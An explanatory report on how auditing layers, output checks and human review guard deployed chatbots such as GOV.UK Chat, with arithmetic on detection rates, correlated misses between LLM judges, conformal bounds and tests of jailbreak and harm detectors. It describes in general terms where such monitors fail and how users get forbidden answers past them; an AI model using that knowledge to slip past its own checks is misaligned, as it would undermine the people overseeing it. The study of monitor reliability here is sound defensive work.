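# Auditing layers and administrator review in deployed AI systems: what they can and cannot guarantee about harm to users

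## How an auditing layer works and what it might promise

An auditing layer is the set of automated checks, human review and records that an organisation places around an AI model to catch harmful output. Organisations use them for chatbots that answer customers, patients and citizens, because the model writes a new answer to each question, so nobody can approve the wording in advance.

The provider is the company that develops the model or system. The deploying organisation makes it available to people, and sometimes one company does both. Administrators at either can see the records, set the rules, and block or release an answer. They can also escalate a case, which means passing it to someone with authority to act. The end user receives the answer, directly or through someone such as a doctor. The law may place different duties on each of these parties.

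The parts are easy to see in GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, because its builders have published so much about it. It uses official guidance to answer questions about topics such as tax, benefits and driving. Anthropic provides the underlying Claude models, the Government Digital Service (GDS) is the deploying organisation, and the GOV.UK AI team has administrator access. GDS opened the chatbot to users of its app in March 2026 without publicity. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May.

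### The path of one answer

LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that, around the launch, Dan Neidle, founder of Tax Policy Associates, asked the chatbot whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare.

A question like his goes through some checks before any model drafts a reply. Software searches it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) during the pilot in October 2025, describes this step and most of the later ones. A language model also looks for jailbreaks (attempts to trick the system into a forbidden answer) and sorts the question by type. The system then searches an index of roughly 100,000 government pages, and the model drafts an answer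 from the results.

The pre-delivery check comes next and examines the draft before the end user sees it. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' technical page, describes it as another call to a language model, which compares the draft with a numbered list of rules against content such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The call returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules the draft has triggered. The team decided on this check in 2024. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), red-team testers, who try to provoke bad behaviour, had exposed problems that the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the model's instructions.

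A pre-delivery check can pass a draft, block it, rewrite it, or hold it for a person. GOV.UK Chat passes or blocks drafts. Google's experimental medical chatbot, g-AMIE, also rewrites them, using a second model that reads each reply and can remove individual medical advice. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE on actors playing patients. Where a system holds drafts, an administrator or a professional reads them and decides whether to release them. GOV.UK Chat's documented process doesn't include such a person. Under the heading "Human review", DSIT says instead that users can check an answer by following the links under it.

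The chatbot told Neidle that he would still be eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit, but it has one, at £100,000. If the service was working as its documents describe, that answer had passed the output check. A check that reads only the text of a draft cannot independently verify a fact about childcare rules. Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) reports the same problem with chatbot answers for refugees. Text-only checks often approved claims they had no means of verifying, such as that a charity existed or a law was current.

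After the system delivers an answer, the Government Digital Service stores the question, the answer and the details of each model response for 12 months, and administrators with permission can read them. According to its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), automated monitoring flags possible problems for staff, and experts read through logs. A flag is a mark that an automated check puts on a message or account that may be harmful. Staff cannot read everything. In the web pilot, users asked 23,838 questions and the team scored 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand, fewer than one in twenty.

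Until the answer is delivered, the user can still escape harm. After that, protection depends on somebody noticing the error, finding the user and reaching them before they act on it. This may be hard even for a willing organisation. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*, a consumer guide, notes that GDS stores chat data separately from users' login identities. This is good for privacy, but it presumably also makes it harder to contact a parent who got a wrong childcare answer. If nobody reaches the user in time, later review can only limit repeats of the error, by letting the team correct the system so that the next parent gets a better answer.

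In a long conversation, an auditing layer can intervene partway through, too late to retract messages the user has already read but in time to change what happens next. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a coaching service for people in therapy, in which a second model follows each conversation in parallel and watches for signs that the user needs human support. If it detects a serious sign, the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the user's therapist or other treating clinician.

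### Why live chat leaves so little time

GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS) in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and users were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster replies. No official could read a draft, look up the guidance and reach a decision in that time. GDS is considering streaming, which shows the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, and says this would mean redesigning some of its safety checks. With streaming, users would already be reading the answer before a check that needs the whole draft could run.

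Live human review is possible if someone pays for it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched each of 100 conversations between real patients and a Google chatbot as it happened. This is sensible for a first trial, but permanently requiring a doctor to watch every conversation would remove much of the reason for having the chatbot.

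Vedadi and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the consultation in two. In the chat, g-AMIE only takes the patient's history, and the automated check is meant to keep out diagnoses and treatment advice. The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. Later, a physician reviews both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The patient waits longer for the diagnosis and treatment advice, which could do the most harm, but a doctor reads them first. Drafted letters and email replies can be reviewed in the same way, because nobody expects them within seconds. Messages in the chat itself still reach the patient after only the automated check.

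### Counting what a check catches

Four measures describe how well a check works. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 draft answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are harmful before any check, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of harmful answers that the check catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, here 90 of 585, or only about 15%. A reviewer would see five or six harmless answers for every harmful one, even though most people would call the check's detection rate good. If the organisation blocks everything flagged, ten harmful answers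 still go out, or a thousand for every million answers checked.

An organisation can work out precision from its own queue, because staff look at what the check flagged. To estimate the detection rate, it has to sample the unflagged answers or test the check on answers already known to be harmful, because the ten missed answers are mixed in with 9,405 harmless ones. The same problem affects a statistic from the GOV.UK Chat pilots. GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts and reported that its safeguards had stopped them all, but an attempt that nobody recognised would be missing from both the count of attempts and the count of those stopped. DSIT is more careful in its record, where it concedes that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

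### What counts as harm

The table also assumes that someone can sort answers into harmful and harmless. This is at least feasible for a single wrong answer, though the line is blurry. GDS reports 90% accuracy for GOV.UK Chat, but its assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard of published guidance. Many of the failures are answers that covered part of the question, so the remaining 10% are not necessarily harmful. Accurate answers can also mislead. Which? found a chatbot answer stating that people earning £12,570 a year do not start paying tax, which is correct but could mislead someone trying to find out when deductions begin.

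Some harm builds up over many conversations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) put addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm in a separate category from ordinary errors. A check that judges one answer at a time cannot account for this kind of harm, because a person can become dependent on a chatbot through hundreds of messages, each of which a reasonable reviewer would pass.

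Other harm falls on people outside the conversation. If a chatbot helps a landlord draft an unlawful eviction notice, the tenant is harmed but never sees the chat and has no feedback button. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that people in this position need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy, because they neither operated the system nor gave it authority.

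An auditing layer can also harm users by wrongly withholding help. If the organisation blocks every flagged draft, users never receive the 495 harmless answers counted as false alarms in the table. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Its safety checks account for only some of the remainder, since ambiguous phrasing and gaps in the guidance also leave people without an answer. Outsiders often cannot tell why a system withholds an answer. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and at first it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including those about the 2020 election. It soon stopped addressing certain political questions, and people speculated that the administration had interfered, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Whatever the cause, an organisation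 that can block harmful answers can also block inconvenient ones, and a user who gets no answer cannot easily tell which kind was blocked.

### Four claims that people run together

When an organisation says that it checks its chatbot's answers, a listener may hear any of these:

1. The organisation performed the check.
2. The check catches a stated share of harmful answers.
3. Harmful answers reach users at no more than a stated rate.
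4. Users suffer less harm than they would without the auditing layer.

Each needs its own evidence. Logs can show that a check ran, but not that it catches much, as the childcare answer illustrates. To support a detection rate, someone has to run the check on answers already known to be harmful or harmless, and the result holds only for similar answers. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that showing an AI agent can do something does not establish how often it succeeds, and that having a takeover button available does not prove that control is effective.

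A detection rate also doesn't determine how much harm gets through. If 5% of drafts were harmful instead of 1%, the check from the table would still catch 90% of them, but 50 harmful answers would go out instead of ten. A new model, or a new group of users with harder questions, could cause that increase without any change to the check. An organisation has to sample delivered answers to support a claim about them.

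It is even harder to tell whether users end up better off. The few answers that the layer misses may be the worst ones, and people who believe that someone is checking may stop checking for themselves. Blocked answers also harm some users. Measuring the overall effect requires comparing how users fare with and without the layer. Ian Murray, the UK minister for digital government, called GOV.UK Chat "much more accurate than the human context", but he was comparing the chatbot's accuracy with people's, which doesn't show what the auditing layer adds to the chatbot.

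The claims also can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. A check that catches only 30% of harmful answers might still reduce harm a good deal if it catches the dangerous ones and rarely blocks anything useful. A very low rate of harmful answers might have nothing to do with the layer if the model seldom produced them in the first place. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a method for examining both how an organisation develops its system and what results, but they say it does not try to establish that the development process causes the results. That would take long studies across many fields.

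### Reasonable and limited assurance

For a user, assurance is a justified statement, by someone able to check, that a claim about the system holds. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the IAASB's international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, sets out two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the organisation ran its output check on every answer between January and June. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, perhaps asking staff more questions and testing fewer controls, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The practitioner then concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the organisation did not run the check.

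Even reasonable assurance is defined in the standard as "less than absolute assurance", because auditors test samples, internal controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. According to the standard, the level of assurance can't ordinarily be quantified, so "reasonable" shouldn't be read as 95% certainty. The standard uses "detection risk" to mean the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a material error. This differs from the share of harmful answers that an automated check misses, and users are exposed to both.

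Brundage and colleagues apply the idea to the companies that build the most capable AI models. At their lowest level, which they also call limited assurance, an auditor typically spends a few weeks examining one system and relies heavily on what the company says. This can expose glaring gaps between policy and documents, but not gaps between the documents and what staff do. The next level takes months, and the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather directly.

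More work by the auditor makes a conclusion more reliable but doesn't change what it covers. The accountants' standard requires suitable criteria first, and criteria that are unsuitable for limited assurance are also unsuitable for reasonable assurance. An auditor could therefore correctly give reasonable assurance that GOV.UK Chat ran its output check on every answer in May 2026, but a parent earning £99,000 would learn nothing about childcare from that assurance.

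## What mathematics can guarantee about checked answers

Mathematics can put an upper limit on how many harmful answers get past an auditing layer, but only if someone has measured a few rates and the conditions behind the calculation still hold. The arithmetic is mostly simple. Maintaining the conditions is harder, and an organisation can break them without noticing.

### A million answers a day

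In a hypothetical service, a model drafts 1,000,000 answers a day. The base rate of harm is 0.1%, so 1,000 of them are harmful. An automated check with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% catches 900 harmful answers a day and misses 100. It also flags 49,950 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, is 900 out of 50,850, or about 1.8%.

The share of flags that are correct is low because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct, assuming the same 900 harmful answers are caught.

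If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flagged answer, the queue takes about 424 hours a day, or 53 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. A reviewer who has to look up a tax rule may need longer. Suppose the service holds each flagged answer until a reviewer decides, and reviewers uphold 70% of the true flags. They block 630 harmful answers and release 270. With the 100 that the check missed, 370 harmful answers still reach users every day, so the check and the reviewers together have a detection rate of 63%. Blocking everything flagged would reduce the 370 to 100, but the service would then refuse nearly 50,000 good answers a day. The 90% and the 70% are assumptions, and later sections report what researchers have measured.

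*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the general formula for the expected number of failures, which is the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate. This is an average, and individual days can be much worse. If harmful answers occur independently, a daily count that averages 370 will usually stay within about 40 of that figure. But if a tax threshold changes overnight and the model keeps repeating the old one, thousands of people could get the same wrong answer that morning.

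The count also depends on what the organisation calls a failure. The same paper compares a strict definition (harmful output only) with broader ones that add failures to refuse and then incoherent text. One model, GPT-OSS, produced incoherent text in 6.1% of its responses. At a million answers a day, incoherent text would account for 61,000 failures under the broadest definition and none under the others. That rate comes from stress-test prompts, however, and would probably differ in ordinary use.

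### Adding a second check

An organisation that considers 100 misses a day too many may add a second check. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful answers. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of harmful answers get past both. In the invented service, that is ten answers a day before any human review.

But the second check may struggle with the same answers as the first. If it misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% gets past both, or 60 answers a day. In general:

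joint miss rate = first check's miss rate × second check's miss rate on the answers that the first missed

To find out how many harmful answers get past both checks, somebody has to run both on the same harmful answers and count the ones that both miss. Testing the second check on its own doesn't give that number.

Independence between checks reduces misses but increases false alarms, which gives reviewers more work. If one flag is enough to send an answer to review, two independent checks that each have a 5% false alarm rate will together flag 9.75% of harmless answers, about 97,400 a day.

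Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks on AI agents, which carry out actions on a computer, miss the same harmful action. The test included 560 actions that a check should block, such as deleting a production database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed. Pairing one judge with a set of 174 fixed text patterns worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

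Yang also converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. When the checks have equal miss rates, this is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the single one. The invented pair that jointly misses 6% is worth 1.2 layers. Pairs of judges in the study were worth about 1.2 to 1.4, and a judge with the text patterns was worth about 1.9 to 2.1. (These ranges count an action as missed if a check merely referred it to a human.)

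The good result for text patterns may not carry over to chatbots, because commands that delete databases tend to look alike, while a wrong income limit looks just like a right one. Even among agent actions, the patterns missed 52.9% of the harmful cases in a collection about cloud services and similar systems, which the default rules did not cover. Yang's tests also detected no connection between the patterns and the judges, but this does not establish that the two were independent.

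Yang found no clear advantage in using a second judge from a different company. Other research gives some reason to expect this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

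None of these three studies measured whether safety checks miss the same harmful answers, and many of the models are now old. (The 60% agreement on wrong options is a different quantity from the 60% in the invented example.) The studies' findings matter most where one model checks another's facts. A judge that makes the same error about childcare rules as the chatbot will approve the chatbot's answer. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used models as judges, a judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

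Part of the overlap may come from answers that are hard for any check. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses to shared difficulty, depending on the measure used, and can't identify the cause of the rest. This makes it hard to predict how much a different kind of judge would help.

Improving one check may not improve the whole system. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the pattern check, that check's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extra rules caught nothing that any panel of three judges had let through.

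A judge's measured miss rate also depends on how the test counts referrals to a human. One judge asked for human review on 47 of the 560 actions. It missed 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if a referral counts as a failure to stop the action. Five of the study's conclusions changed with this choice. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study doesn't show which count is closer to the truth. In the invented service, the correct count is between the two, because reviewers uphold 70% of the true flags and release the rest.

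### What a clean sample proves

The service could have experts read a random sample of delivered answers instead of multiplying assumed rates. If they read 3,000 and find nothing harmful, that is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the rate of harmful answers is zero.

If a share p of delivered answers is harmful, the chance that n random answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a sample contains no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, or about 0.1% for 3,000 answers.

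At a million answers a day, 0.1% is about 1,000 harmful answers. The invented model produces that many with no auditing layer, so the clean sample hasn't ruled out that the layer does nothing. If 370 harmful answers a day were getting through, a sample of 3,000 would still contain none about a third of the time. To lower the bound to 100 a day, experts would have to read about 30,000 answers without finding a harmful one, which would take 250 hours at 30 seconds each.

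Published safety tests are often smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of test prompts, the largest with 2,100. A clean result on all 2,100 gives an upper bound of one harmful output in 701. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts, and a clean result there gives a bound of one in 174. A model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would still get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time. Seven of the eight sets are large enough for a clean result to rule out a failure rate of 1%. But their prompts are chosen to provoke harmful output, so the bounds apply to similar prompts, not to ordinary questions.

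Even a perfectly representative test can miss rare failures, because it covers far fewer answers than the service gives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes this point and proposes a way to forecast failures at full scale from far fewer queries. In the invented service, a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers would reach users ten times a day, but it has a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 3,000.

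The bound also assumes that the experts recognise every harmful answer they read. If they recognise only 70% and find none in a sample of 3,000, the upper bound is about 0.14%, or some 1,400 answers a day. A later section discusses how to estimate the number of harmful answers the experts miss.

### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

An organisation can use a clean sample to assess a system it has already built. With conformal risk control, the organisation instead chooses an acceptable error rate first, and the method searches for a setting of the check that meets it. This doesn't require any theory of how the model works. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) describes a version for systems that either deliver an answer or abstain by withholding it.

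The organisation first gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 for how reliable it seems. One option is to ask the model the same question ten times and measure how often the new answers match the original. The system delivers answers that score above some threshold. To choose the threshold, the organisation needs a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have already labelled as right or wrong.

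Suppose the calibration set has 2,000 answers, of which 480 are wrong, and the target is an error rate of at most 10% among delivered answers. (These figures are also invented, and the error rate is far higher than the service's 0.1% to make the steps easier to follow.) For each threshold, the organisation calculates the error rate among the answers that reach it and adds a safety margin for chance variation in the sample. The sum is an upper bound on the true error rate.

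| Threshold | Answers at or above it | Wrong | Error rate | Safety margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| 0.8 | 1,200 | 72 | 6.0% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.7 | 1,500 | 120 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 11.2% |

The organisation tests thresholds in order from the strictest down. It stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds 10% and keeps the previous one, here 0.8. Fixing the order in advance matters because someone who tried 200 thresholds and picked the most convenient one that passed would have 200 chances to find one that passed by luck.

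The margin in the table is √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of answers at or above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance of certifying a threshold whose true error rate is above the target. Kotte sets δ at 10%. The margin shrinks slowly as n grows. To certify a rate of 0.1% with this formula, the organisation would need about 1.5 million labelled answers, even if every one was harmless. With another formula in the same paper, which accounts for how much the errors vary, it would need about 7,000.

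Some versions of the method guarantee less than this. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that the standard guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets an organisation might have drawn. With 500 labelled cases and a 10% target, there is a 48% chance that the set it drew gives a true error rate above 10%. A larger safety margin fixes this for one calibration set of a given size. An organisation that keeps adding labelled answers and resetting the threshold needs a still larger margin, because each reset is another chance for the true error rate to exceed the target. Hultberg and colleagues derive a margin that covers all the resets together.

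### The minimum share to withhold

No choice of threshold can get around a simple limit. Let μ be the error rate before checking, α the target error rate among delivered answers, and p the share of answers that the system delivers. If the system meets the target, delivered answers contribute at most αp to the overall error rate. Withheld answers contribute at most 1 − p, which happens when every one of them is wrong. So:

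μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the smallest share that the system can withhold:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

With μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, the model must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its answers. Kotte uses these figures for the study's largest model, which was finding names in news articles. The smallest model got 42% wrong and would have to withhold at least 35.6% at the same α.

A system reaches the minimum only if its score separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly. In the table above, the threshold of 0.8 withheld 800 of the 2,000 answers (40%), and 392 of them were right. A score that did this perfectly would have withheld about 312 answers, all of them wrong.

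When harm is rare, the minimum number of answers a check must withhold is small. To cut the invented service's rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.01%, a perfect check would withhold about 900 answers a day. The service's actual check flags 50,850 to catch the same number, so the difficulty for this service is telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

The derivation assumes that the system can only deliver an answer or withhold it. If the system rewrites a bad answer, or a person corrects it, the error rate can fall while every user still gets an answer.

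In a preprint, Kotte tested the method on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. The tasks were extracting names or data fields, answering factual questions and answering multiple-choice questions, and none of them measured harm to users. At targets of 20% or stricter, the best of three formulas for the upper bound certified only 80 combinations, because most of the models made far more errors than the targets allowed and the method correctly did not certify them. In the main run, all 80 certified combinations stayed within their targets on new answers from the same dataset. Kotte used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones would probably make fewer errors, so fewer answers would need to be withheld.

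### When the questions change

All of these guarantees assume that future answers resemble the calibration set. Kotte tested what happens when they don't by applying thresholds set on news articles to social media posts or Wikipedia, and thresholds set on trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate among delivered answers exceeded the 10% target, and the two that met the target delivered almost no answers.

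These were hard transfers. The models got between 40% and 84% of answers wrong on the new datasets, so any system that met the target would have had to withhold at least a third of its answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about mild changes, but it shows that a threshold can stop working without any warning from the method itself. A gentler test split datasets in their original order, which for the news articles was by date. In the original run, fixed thresholds missed their targets in 15 of 25 cases. A method that adjusted the threshold after each answer missed in only one case, although it did no better than fixed thresholds on the 16 hard transfers.

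Another monitor in the same study had no violations on those 16 transfers. It received the correct answer to every question, including those where the system withheld its own answer. Kotte proves that learning about errors only in delivered answers is not enough if there is no limit on how the data can change. A chatbot operator usually knows even less. For example, a parent who gets a wrong answer about childcare may discover it months later and never report it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that organisations should treat auditing as continuous statistical monitoring because both the data and users' behaviour change after launch. They acknowledge that labels may arrive late or not at all.

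Some changes in the mix of questions are easier to handle. If tax questions double every January, the organisation can give those in its calibration set more weight. Hultberg and colleagues extend their guarantee to changes like this, provided the organisation knows exactly how the mix has changed. Reweighting can't help with a kind of question that never appeared in the calibration set, because there are no examples to reweight. The guarantees also give little protection against determined users, who can keep changing their questions until something gets through.

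### Certifying an answer while the model writes it

The methods described so far judge a finished answer, so they don't suit a service that streams its text. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li) combines a check on partial answers with a statistical guarantee. A second model, the guardrail, examines the text each time the writing model completes a claim, usually at the end of a sentence or line. If the guardrail rates the text as too risky, the system deletes the latest claim and tries again. If the system gets stuck, it randomly changes the writing model's internal state to produce different text.

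Because the system rewrites instead of withholding, the minimum derived above doesn't apply to it. In one comparison it took about seven seconds per answer, or under five when it reused earlier computation. Generating ten complete answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds. A live service would still have to hold back each claim until the guardrail had passed it.

To get the guarantee, Kang and colleagues run the system on a calibration set, average the risk scores and calculate an upper bound on the true average. In tests on two sets of harmful requests, the risk stayed below 10% for every setting they had certified at that limit.

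But "risk" here is a guardrail model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be unsafe. No person labels the answers as harmful or harmless for the certificate. If the guardrail rates a dangerous answer about medicine doses as almost certainly safe, that answer counts as almost no risk. The system also keeps rewriting an answer until it passes a guardrail, so a low score from the same guardrail is weak evidence that the answer is safe. Kotte's method is stricter because it compares answers with known correct ones, but somebody has to supply those.

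The method also assumes that an answer is unsafe if any opening part of it is unsafe, which fits conversation poorly. An answer that states a dangerous myth and then corrects it would violate this assumption, and the system might delete the myth before the model reached the correction.

### Who the guarantee covers

A bound of 0.1% applies to the average over many answers, so some groups can fare much worse. If all 1,000 harmful drafts in the invented service came from 10,000 questions about one benefit, the people asking about it would face an error rate of 10% before checking, and everyone else would face none. The organisation could calculate a separate bound for this group if it had enough labelled answers about that benefit.

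The average is also a poor guide to what happens to one person over time. If 370 harmful answers per million get through, someone who asks ten typical questions a day would receive about 1.4 harmful answers a year on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of receiving at least one is about 74%. An organisation can therefore truthfully report that more than 99.9% of its answers are harmless even though most people who use the system this much receive a harmful answer within a year.

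The guarantee applies only to what the labels measure. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that safety still lacks a precise specification in many settings. They describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and the developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups. ProPublica and the developer were using different definitions of fairness, and a larger sample would not have settled which one to use.

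Harm that builds up over many messages, such as dependence on a chatbot, is even harder to include in these calculations. If each message is harmless on its own, the measured error rate is zero. An organisation could label whole conversations instead, or follow users for months, but each conversation or user would then count as only one case. It would need 3,000 users with no harmful outcomes to get the same 0.1% bound as from 3,000 harmless answers.

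## Tests of automated checks on real and constructed failures

The 90% detection rate in the invented service was an assumption. In researchers' tests, real checks have had detection rates from near zero to 99%, and the same product can score well on one test and badly on another. The result depends on how the check works, how much of the conversation it reads, and whether its developers had the kind of harm being tested in mind.

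### Three kinds of check

The simplest check is a set of fixed rules that flags text containing certain words or patterns. GOV.UK Chat uses such rules to find card numbers and email addresses in questions. Rules are fast and cheap to run, and an administrator can see why one flagged a text, but they don't account for context. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) discusses a blocklist that removes any text containing a listed sexual term. Lists like this also suppress writing by sex educators and LGBTQ people. Longer patterns can be more precise. In *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), a set of patterns designed to catch attempts to manipulate a chatbot wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%), including some role-play and creative writing.

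A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories such as violence or self-harm. OpenAI's Moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard are classifiers. They can recognise a threat that contains no forbidden word, but their developers choose the categories in advance and differ on what belongs in each one. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* ran three classifiers on 257,210 sentences that a group of simpler filters had all passed. The strictest flagged 10,800 of them and the most lenient flagged 3,921.

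An organisation can also give a general language model a written policy and ask whether an answer breaks it, as GOV.UK Chat does with its output check. Editing the policy changes what the check looks for, but each call usually takes longer and costs more than running a small classifier. Some developers now train models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, specifically to apply whatever policy they receive.

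### How much of the conversation a check reads

Many checks read only one message, or only the latest question and its reply. Suppose a user mentions that she is pregnant and asks ten messages later whether she can take a certain painkiller. A check that reads only the last exchange could pass an answer that would be fine for most people but dangerous during pregnancy.

A check that rereads the whole conversation after each turn takes a lot of compute. Over 20 turns, it reads 210 turns' worth of text, compared with 20 for a check that reads each turn once. Training on long conversations is similarly compute-intensive, and *Defensive M2S* (2026) proposes compressing the conversation to avoid this.

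Checks seem to make fewer errors when they also read the user's earlier messages. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested the same check on the same conversations with and without those messages. Given only the user's current message, the check wrongly flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. Given all the user's messages so far, those rates fell to 22.0% and 4.2%.

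*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) compared several checks on about 14,000 conversations. A check that evaluated each turn separately caught 47.1% of the harmful conversations, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3%, both with a false alarm rate of 5.8%. Some of that difference probably comes from Opus being a much stronger model. The paper's own model, which evaluates whole conversations, caught over 92% with a false alarm rate of 2.8%. The study is about people trying to get forbidden answers, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary users who receive bad advice.

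### Replaying 68 documented failures

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested automated checks on real failures. The researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 that had a published conversation. In one, Meta's BlenderBot told a user that some governments considered a Dutch politician a terrorist. For each failure, the researchers wrote a corrected version that changed only the chatbot's side. They ran all 136 conversations through ten moderation systems and three general language models given a written policy.

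| Check | Reads | Failures caught (of 68) | Detection rate | False alarms (of 68) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Single messages | 7 | 10.3% | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Single messages | 8 | 11.8% | 0 | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | Last turn | 24 | 35.3% | 12 | 17.6% |
| Llama Guard + Prompt Guard | Last message | 29 | 42.6% | 12 | 17.6% |
| Mistral Moderation | Last turn | 29 | 42.6% | 19 | 27.9% |
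| Azure AI Content Safety | Single messages | 33 | 48.5% | 1 | 1.5% |
| Granite Guardian | Last turn | 34 | 50.0% | 17 | 25.0% |
| Lakera | Last turn | 38 | 55.9% | 33 | 48.5% |
| LangChain Eval | Single messages | 47 | 69.1% | 8 | 11.8% |
| LLM Guard | Single messages | 52 | 76.5% | 35 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole conversation | 51 | 75.0% | 2 | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Whole conversation | 60 | 88.2% | 3 | 4.4% |
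| GPT-4o | Whole conversation | 61 | 89.7% | 5 | 7.4% |

The last column divides the paper's counts of false alarms by the 68 corrected conversations. The paper prints different rates under the heading FPR (false positive rate), which appear to be one minus precision. For LLM Guard, the paper divides 35 false alarms by all 87 flags and gets 40%, but dividing by the 68 corrected conversations gives 51.5%. This mistake makes the printed rates too low for LLM Guard and Lakera and too high for most of the others.

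LLM Guard had the highest detection rate of the ten moderation systems, but it also flagged half of the corrected conversations. The two systems with no false alarms missed almost all the failures. The general models did much better on both detection and false alarms. Reading the whole conversation can't be the only reason, because LangChain Eval also uses a general model but judges one message at a time, and it still caught 69.1% of the failures.

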